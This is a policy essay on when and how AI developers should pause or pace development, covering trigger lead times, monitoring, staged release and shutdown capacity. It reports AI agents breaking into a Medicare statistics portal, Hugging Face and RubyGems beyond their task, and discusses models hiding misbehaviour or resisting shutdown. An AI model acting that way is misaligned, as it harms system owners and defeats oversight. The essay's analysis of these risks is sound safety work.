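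Published risk reports help when evidence is ambiguous, but they are a weaker remedy for hidden evidence, because a company can't report what it hasn't detected. Anthropic now promises a report every three to six months, with its estimate of the overall risk and its reasons for continuing. In a report, a company can say that the risk is uncertain, whereas a threshold forces it to declare whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky expects companies to be more honest when a frank conclusion doesn't automatically oblige them to pause.

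Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They welcome the reports but note that the company still judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. The policy requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable", which they call a very high bar, and Anthropic itself considers the published report significantly redacted.

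## Acting when the evidence comes late

Clear evidence can still arrive too late. A developer can estimate how early its trigger has to fire by adding up the delays between a model gaining a capability and the safeguards being ready.

### The arithmetic of lead time

Suppose a company tests its models every three months. A capability that appears just after one test can go unnoticed for three months. Analysing the results then takes a month, deciding what to do takes another, and building the safeguards takes three. If the measured capability doubles every four months, it grows fourfold over those eight months, so the company has to set the trigger at a quarter of the level it considers dangerous.

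The best-known doubling times come from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon". It gives models many software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, not how long it can work alone. In January, METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go. The last column of the table shows where the trigger must be set if a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month.

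| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.4 times | 68 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 6.7 times | 24 hours |

The example's four months is close to the middle row. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months, but attributes the figure to METR's original plot, which showed about seven months.

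All three triggers were beyond what METR could measure well. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November it released a version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress is still exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

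The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the fourfold growth between 3.5-fold and 4.7-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizons were too low by that much, a trigger set at 40 hours would fire at a true level of 92 hours, and the company would have about three months left instead of eight.

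A time horizon measures capability, so it can tell a company how much time it has, but not whether alignment is hard.

### What lateness does to the value of a pause

In the running example, a pause triggered by the middle cut-off has a net value of 3.4, which is a gain of 4.8 from pausing in hard worlds minus a loss of 1.4 from false alarms. Late evidence reduces only the gain. If it halves the pause's benefit in hard worlds from +20 to +10, the gain falls to 2.4 and the net value to 1.0. The pause breaks even when that benefit is about 5.8.

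A late pause also needs stronger evidence. With a benefit of 10 and a false-alarm loss of 10, pausing is worthwhile only if the probability of the hard world is at least 1/2, up from 1/3 before. The strict cut-off is now slightly better than the middle one (1.15 against 1.0).

The developer may do better with a less accurate trigger that fires sooner. If a test score rises as a model develops, it passes the lax cut-off before the middle one. If the lax cut-off fires early enough to keep the full benefit of 20, it is worth 2.2. The middle cut-off is worth less than that once lateness reduces its benefit by more than a quarter.

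Halving the benefit from 200 to 100 lowers the value of the middle cut-off from 46.6 to 22.6. Pausing immediately is worth 53, which is one reason some critics want to pause before any trigger fires.

### How evidence comes late

Some evidence is late because good studies are slow. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That judgement came almost four months after the date it concerned, and Anthropic had finished training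 two more models in the meantime. (Bank regulators have had similar trouble with capital triggers that lagged behind events.)

Capability can also jump, whereas a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level assumes smooth growth. If one model scores just below the trigger and the next is five times as capable, the company has a dangerous model before any alarm. It is also hard to tell a jump from a faster trend. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that capability stepped up once, at the Mythos model, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, and a single step no longer fits the data.

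A faster trend also uses up the safety margin sooner. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 refers to scores on a benchmark index, which METR says might exaggerate the real improvement, so it doesn't translate directly into time horizons. But if the doubling time fell from four months to two, capability would grow sixteenfold in eight months, and a trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous level would leave only four months before that level was reached.

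A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so a trigger tied to release would have missed that period. Tests designed for release can also miss problems. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing deployment tests had not captured.

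Sometimes the first evidence of a problem is the harm itself. OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation activity for other victims only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. A first incident can still warn people of a larger one, but only if they hear about it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

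### The Medicare portal

The search after the Hugging Face incident turned up a case in which disclosure was also slow. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent was an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and was running without the full safeguards of its public products. The model found a way to run commands on the server, read internal files and write files of its own. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

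Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's notice | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the notice until the agency took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

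The notice was an email to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, collects security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had some reason for caution, because even after four weeks its notice contained an apparent mistake. The email told the agency that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A preliminary notice would still have let the agency close the hole while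 OpenAI checked the details.

Public criticism focused on how long OpenAI took to report the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken 84 days to tell the government. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for most of that time, so faster disclosure could have saved at most 29 days. The Australian government didn't notice the break-in either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will ask why.

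Slow disclosure also delays everyone else's triggers. Suppose another government had promised to act whenever an AI agent broke into a public system without being asked. That government would have learned of this case about three months late. At METR's fastest rate, AI capability doubles in about that time.

### Setting the trigger earlier

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level, but the slower capability grows, the more likely the company is to act earlier than necessary. At a doubling time of 196 days, that trigger would fire about 13 months before the danger, nearly five months earlier than the company needs. Ramez Naam gives a reason to expect growth this slow in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly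 between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

A wide safety margin can be strict enough to cover models that companies have already published. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, for example, which used about four and five times the limit, respectively. The margin would still shrink every year as better algorithms make models trained at a given scale more capable, but the treaty would let its members change the limits.

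A forecast can serve as the trigger instead. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a measurement.

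It is unclear whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research enough to meet the threshold in the company's policy. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its study of Anthropic, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR estimates that the current speed-up is a factor of about 2, but says it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

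Forecasts can err in either direction. Naam thinks the popular ones are too high, but Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR found much more. But a forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to be better than a late measurement. Suppose a forecast triggers action in 80% of hard worlds, early enough to keep the full benefit of 20. It would do at least as well as the late trigger, which is worth 1.0, as long as it triggered action in no more than 54% of easy worlds.

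A developer can reduce this burden by responding to the forecast with something less drastic than a pause. In the eight-month example, the company could start work on safeguards when the forecast came and pause only when a test confirmed the danger. If the safeguards were ready by then, the remaining delays would add up to five months. Capability would grow by a factor of 2.4 during those delays instead of 4, so the trigger for the pause could rise from 25% to 42% of the dangerous level. In the easy world, a false forecast would lead to some unnecessary engineering but no pause.

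### Finding out sooner

Testing during training shortens the first delay and makes jumps easier to catch, because the developer sees intermediate versions of a model. If the company in the example tested every month instead of every three, its total delay would fall to six months and it could set the trigger at 35% of the dangerous level. But monthly tests would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm per quarter in the easy world from 20% to 49%, assuming the middle cut-off and independent results.

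Thorough tests are also hard to repeat that often. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. A developer could run simple automated tests throughout training and do the full evaluation only when one of them gives a worrying result.

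The wait can be much shorter for misbehaviour that a monitor can see as it happens. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on much of its models' work with tools, and they should raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably broken a critical security rule, the staff responsible have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is the rule-out standard with a time limit, so indecision leads to a pause instead of more delay. A similar alert in June might have cut the 54 days to an hour, provided the monitor recognised what the agent was doing.

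Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A false alarm does fairly little harm, because staff stop one activity and can restart it once they understand the alert. This approach doesn't carry over to a company-wide pause, because staff can check within half an hour whether an agent has left its permitted network, but nobody could work out how hard alignment is in that time.

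Deadlines for disclosure are even easier to adopt. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. The framework aims for a public report within six business days in simple cases and 12 in those that need minor investigation, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that these include cases that affect outsiders, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Rushing a public report could show attackers a hole that the victim hasn't closed, but a private warning doesn't carry that risk. If the six-business-day deadline had covered private warnings, Services Australia would have had one by 20 August, three weeks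 before the email came.

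## Planning the stages: risk ceilings, compute shares and limited release

Delays in getting evidence do less damage if a developer has taken only a small step since its last test. Staged scaling keeps the steps in capability, access and safety spending small, and it needs a rule for how large the next step may be.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that the letter was general enough to cover many policies. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, set out four specific options in *How to pace the US frontier*, calling them tentative.

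### Four ways to pace development

The simplest is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power ("compute") to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training new ones. They could still prepare for the end of the pause, for instance by stockpiling training data.

Minimum compute shares would let some development continue. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for it and share the benefits with its rivals.

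Under a lag on research models, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a new model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The lag's effect also adjusts without a trigger, because it slows development a lot if AI is speeding up research quickly and very little if it isn't.

The last option is to cap risk itself, such as at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

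| Option | What someone has to measure | What adjusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether all compute serves customers | Ends when the government can enforce another option |
| Minimum compute shares | How companies use their compute, and how capable their unreleased models are | Measured capability; the safety share starts at 5% and rises to 25% if it yields safety progress without much capability progress |
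| Nine-month lag | Which model does what work, and whether that work counts as AI research | Measured capability |
| Risk cap of 1% a month | The probability of catastrophe at each company | New evidence, and whether China regulates or accelerates |

AI Futures Project would introduce these roughly in order, choosing either the compute shares or the lag, and considers a well-run risk cap the best. Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk cap slows companies down when the danger is greatest. The cap also gives companies a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model, which may be more useful than slowing everything. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and a monthly cap does little to encourage investment in long-term alignment research.

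The 1% comes from a worked example. Suppose it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. Suppose also that regulation could cut this risk to 40% without letting China take the lead. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk comes to about 0.95% per company per month. If regulation lengthened the period to 30 months, the monthly risk per company would have to average about 0.6%. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

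Assessors would need the same access as employees to make such estimates. OpenAI's four outside assessors, who started work in November, receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

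The forecasters are confident that aggressive pacing should start around when AI fully automates coding, which their median estimates put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, though all want to begin with a moderate trial.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A country with rivals can't slow down indefinitely, so it may want to limit both the risk and the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans who modelled learning by doing), works out when a regulator can promise both limits.

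In his model, a company divides its compute among customers (45% at first), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as better models help with it. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous.

Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard is the rate at which it arrives per month, given that it hasn't happened yet:

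hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(-S)

The danger of running a model accumulates over time, while the danger of training a stronger one depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long that takes. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, since a rival could overtake at any point. Full speed takes 18 months, so the company has at most 30 months.

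The main calculation shows how productive safety research has to be.

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, meaning that a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
2. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. (Returns diminish steeply. Twenty times the usual safety compute speeds up learning only 2.74 times.)
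3. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of learning, which fits within the 30.
4. If safety research were less productive, the learning would take proportionately longer. It would exceed 30 months once productivity fell below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed level.

If a regulator can't rule out a productivity below 0.57, no rule lets it promise both the risk ceiling and the deadline. If productivity is higher, a company still has to find time to develop its models.

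Gan's solution is a schedule he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability constant. Its compute quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The requirement is higher than 0.57 because some compute goes to development and training stronger models adds its own danger. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a less demanding version is enough, with 7.5 months of learning followed by 21% of compute for development, 40% for safety and 39% for customers.

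| Schedule | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% at the assumed productivity | 0 |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69; 2% at the assumed productivity | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 8% at the assumed productivity | 4.1% |

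Comparing 8% with 75% slightly understates the benefit, because the risk at full speed would be above 75% if productivity were only 0.69. Customers would also lose more in the short run. They would lose everything for the first two years under the 12-month version, and about half even under the other version.

### Why a late pause can't repair an earlier breach

At full speed, the hazard crosses the ceiling after about 13 months. If the company carries on until month 14 and then pauses to do safety research, the research makes later models safer, but the company has already broken the ceiling. If people lost control during that month, nothing learned afterwards would help.

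The hazard must therefore stay below the ceiling before a pause, during it, and after development resumes, which can leave only a narrow window for starting one. In one version of Gan's model, stronger AI models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end. Without a ceiling, a 12-month pause is then best at about month 9. With a ceiling about three times looser than the original, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers don't learn enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. With the original ceiling, no 12-month pause meets all three conditions.

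This limits the case for pausing late. Bostrom may be right that researchers learn more from stronger systems, but a planner who waits for them still has to stop before the hazard crosses the threshold.

A ceiling on the hazard is a weak guarantee by itself, even if nobody breaks it. If the hazard remained at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on total risk would address the problem directly, but it would have to work within the same deadline.

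### Judgments, not measurements

The 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the year of lead all come from the forecasters' worked example. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would account for the whole drop from 75% to 40%. For that to happen, Gan calculates, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, an effect nobody has measured.

Some of the results don't depend much on these inputs. The thresholds are still 0.57 and 0.69 if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% and the ceiling shrinks in proportion. They fall to 0.50 and 0.59 if full-speed development takes 36 months. But learn-then-replay depends heavily on early research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the schedule needs productivity slightly above the assumed level, so it fails in the model's main scenario.

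Alignment can be hard because productivity is low, and in that case some of the pacing options do harm. The table shows how each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, assuming that full speed carries a 75% risk in every column. Every rule except the last uses up a year of lead. For the lag rule, that means a lag of 21 months instead of nine.

| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter of that | Research achieves nothing |
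|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | -58.6 | -15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | -54.8 | -20.8 | -4.9 |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | -12.3 | -6.4 | -3.6 |
| Lag on research models | -6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Ceiling on hazard | -10.5 | +24.5 | Impossible to meet |
| More safety compute, taken only from customers | -29.1 | -7.4 | 0 |

The ceiling, the lag and the compute shares all lengthen the time people are exposed to dangerous models. If safety research achieves little in that time, the harm from the extra exposure outweighs the gain. Taking compute for safety research from customers doesn't change the pace of development, so it can't backfire in this way. The early pauses help a little even when research achieves nothing, because compute keeps growing while the company waits, and the company then gets through the most dangerous stretch faster.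 That benefit could disappear if faster progress is more dangerous.

Setting compute shares fixes the dates but leaves the risk uncertain, whereas a risk ceiling fixes the monthly risk but leaves the delay uncertain. If productivity were half the assumed level, the ceiling would delay development by 25 months, about twice what the deadline allows.

### Releasing a model in steps

Companies can also widen access to a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. In February, it announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how convincing the models' text was and how to detect it, while OpenAI watched for misuse and found no strong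 evidence of it. OpenAI couldn't recall a version once it was published, so it had to use each release to judge whether the next would be safe.

The release stages used in 2026 mostly control who can use a model, and companies can change that access later. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which brought a large jump in cyber capability, to selected organisations so that defenders could find and fix security flaws first. By November it was offering one underlying model in two forms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that anyone can use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has verified. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. Wide use helps a company learn where its filters are too strict, but a restricted stage provides little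 evidence of how well they resist attack, because vetted users seldom try to get round them.

McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that in June OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first, with the government "approving access customer by customer". In September, GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organisations first.

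The next step came on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a few vetted customers got it first. All approved customers of the company's security programme would get it within weeks, and could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber immediately. The delay is useful because it gives defenders time to close holes. OpenAI's researchers had already found 81 serious Firefox flaws with the new model, and Mozilla had begun to fix them. But a release that follows a timetable is staged only if bad results can stop it.

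A version of Astra failed at one of these steps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November.

Because a misaligned model can do harm before its release, OpenAI also stages its safeguards. It relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for stages within training too, with companies required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument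 used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

### Safety spending that follows the evidence

Safety spending can also rise and fall in steps. The Institute for Progress proposes that if automated AI research crosses a severe-risk threshold, companies should have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to safety research, society's defences or wider use of existing models. It doesn't think this is justified yet, but wants the government to prepare guidelines.

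A capability threshold alone would raise spending even if alignment turned out to be easy, so the hypothetical plan below is based on how much work each new model needs to meet the same standard of behaviour. Its numbers are placeholders. An outside evaluator reviews the company every three months, using tests that the company has kept out of training.

| What the review finds | Safety share of compute | Larger training runs |
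|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | Allowed |
| For two reviews in a row, the newest model needed no more work than the last, and no corrected misbehaviour came back | Down one step, but never below 5% | Allowed |
| The newest model needed at least 50% more work, or corrected misbehaviour came back in a new setting | 25% | Only once the misbehaviour has stopped |
| The same problem appears again at 25% | 50% | None |
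| Six months at 50% produce no measurable improvement | 50%, on different methods | None, and the company seeks a wider pause |

One bad review raises the share of compute spent on safety, but lowering it takes two good ones, because a model that hides its misbehaviour also produces good reviews. A mistaken increase from 10% to 25% diverts 15% of the company's compute for about half a year. The extra compute should come first from compute used to serve customers, since in Gan's model that helps or does nothing at every level of productivity.

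Giving safety a larger share of compute has diminishing returns. On the model's assumed curve, raising the share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by 62%, and doubling it to 50% adds only 29%. Halving the hazard takes about eight months at 5%, five at 25% and nearly four at 50%. If alignment is hard, the company therefore needs more time as well as more compute, so the plan also stops larger training runs.

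A long run of good reviews wouldn't justify unlimited scaling. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

The company would have a reason to under-report how much work a model needed, so the evaluator should count the compute and staff time itself. Those records would also give regulators a first estimate of how productive safety research is. The estimate would be rough, because a company could get much better at removing the misbehaviour its tests detect without lowering the risk of losing control by nearly as much.

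## Keeping the ability to stop

A plan to halt larger training runs after a bad review works only if somebody can halt them. In the running example, pausing at the middle cut-off is worth 3.4 if a pause brings +20 in the hard world, and 46.6 if it brings +200. Both values fall to zero if nobody can pause.

A partial ability to stop may be worth less than it looks, because a misaligned system might resist or evade a shutdown. If the pause always works in the easy world but only half the time in the hard one, its value falls from 3.4 to 1.0, because the developer gets half of the gain but still bears the full loss from false alarms.

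### What must exist beforehand

A company can stop its own training if its board can give the order and its engineers can cut off the cluster. It is harder for a government to stop several companies, and harder still for two governments to stop each other. Governments need legal authority, knowledge of where the compute is, a way to check that training has stopped, people empowered to decide, and a working shutdown procedure.

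The US government has some of the legal authority needed to stop AI development. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Both measures restricted access to finished models, so stopping the training of a new model would require a power that applies earlier.

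Keeping the ability to stop also requires knowing where the chips are. In a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, Scher and colleagues propose locating them through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Existing chips are harder, and Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would help, since the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

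Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out what it is doing. The Institute for Progress lists several tools for this. Inspectors could infer the type of work from metered power use, or rerun a small sample of the work to check it against what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. None of these tools is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Until the tools exist, governments that want a reliable international agreement would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres. The institute warns that "pacing" could then mean pausing in practice.

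The US government also lacks institutions that could spot the warning signs, advise political leaders and coordinate a response. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. It also wants the centre to write guidelines for very fast AI progress, mostly because writing them would make officials and companies plan for the "day after".

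### MIRI's off switch

MIRI has the most ambitious proposal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team calls for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The team distinguishes three uses: an emergency response to something like a rogue system, a pause of months or years, and a long moratorium.

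The team mainly asks that humanity keep the option to halt AI development. Creating that option doesn't commit anyone to using it, and people who doubt that AI will escape control might still want it as a defence against terrorism or destabilising weapons. MIRI does want to use it, but the team would have the world halt when there is enough political will. That is a weak trigger because political will may have little to do with how hard alignment is.

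The draft treaty goes further and would start the halt without waiting for a trigger. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so the halt should start before anyone trains a dangerous one. Once a system can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control the use of chips as well as training, which is far more intrusive.

Besides the limits on training, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. (An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) A council that starts with the US and China would run the agreement. Members would enforce it with sanctions first and could then disrupt a violator's project. The restrictions would start unconditionally, but they might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving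 problems, with agreement on which methods work and strong controls on misuse. The drafters concede that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Tools without a pause

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, asks for much less. It calls on the US government to work with other countries on technical and legal means of controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter is easy to misread. A Deseret News (2026) column summarised it as a call to slow down until people can control the models, although it also quoted the line that society "may need the option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause.

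Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the open letter's wording, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. The letter commits the companies to nothing. In September, a group of state lawmakers asked for more, calling on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

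The Institute for Progress responded to the employees' letter with its if-then plan for moving resources away from automated AI research once a threshold is crossed. Until then, it recommends only preparatory steps that would be useful even if the risk proves small and that don't put careful companies at a disadvantage. These conditions are close to the earlier sorting procedure's test for acting now. The think tank's 23 recommendations include prizes for verification tools, a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and tighter chip exports to lengthen the American lead.

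### Breakout time

A proposal published shortly before the US-China summit in September 2026 takes its threshold from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get a bomb, at a year or more, so that others could react if it broke the terms.

An AI agreement would do the same by capping capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to build a dangerous system, meaning one that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out an attack with a biological weapon. The target is long partly because the estimate could easily be wrong, so an expected three years might turn out to be one, and partly because each AI model helps to build the next, whereas enriched uranium doesn't speed up enrichment.

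This builds lead time into the threshold, but the cap could fall below the capability of existing models. The proposal's author thinks fully self-improving AI may be only one or two years away at the current pace. Regulators would have to slow that pace by limiting chips, or move the starting point back by destroying the weights of the most capable models. They could allow a stronger model if they allowed fewer chips.

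### The US-China channel

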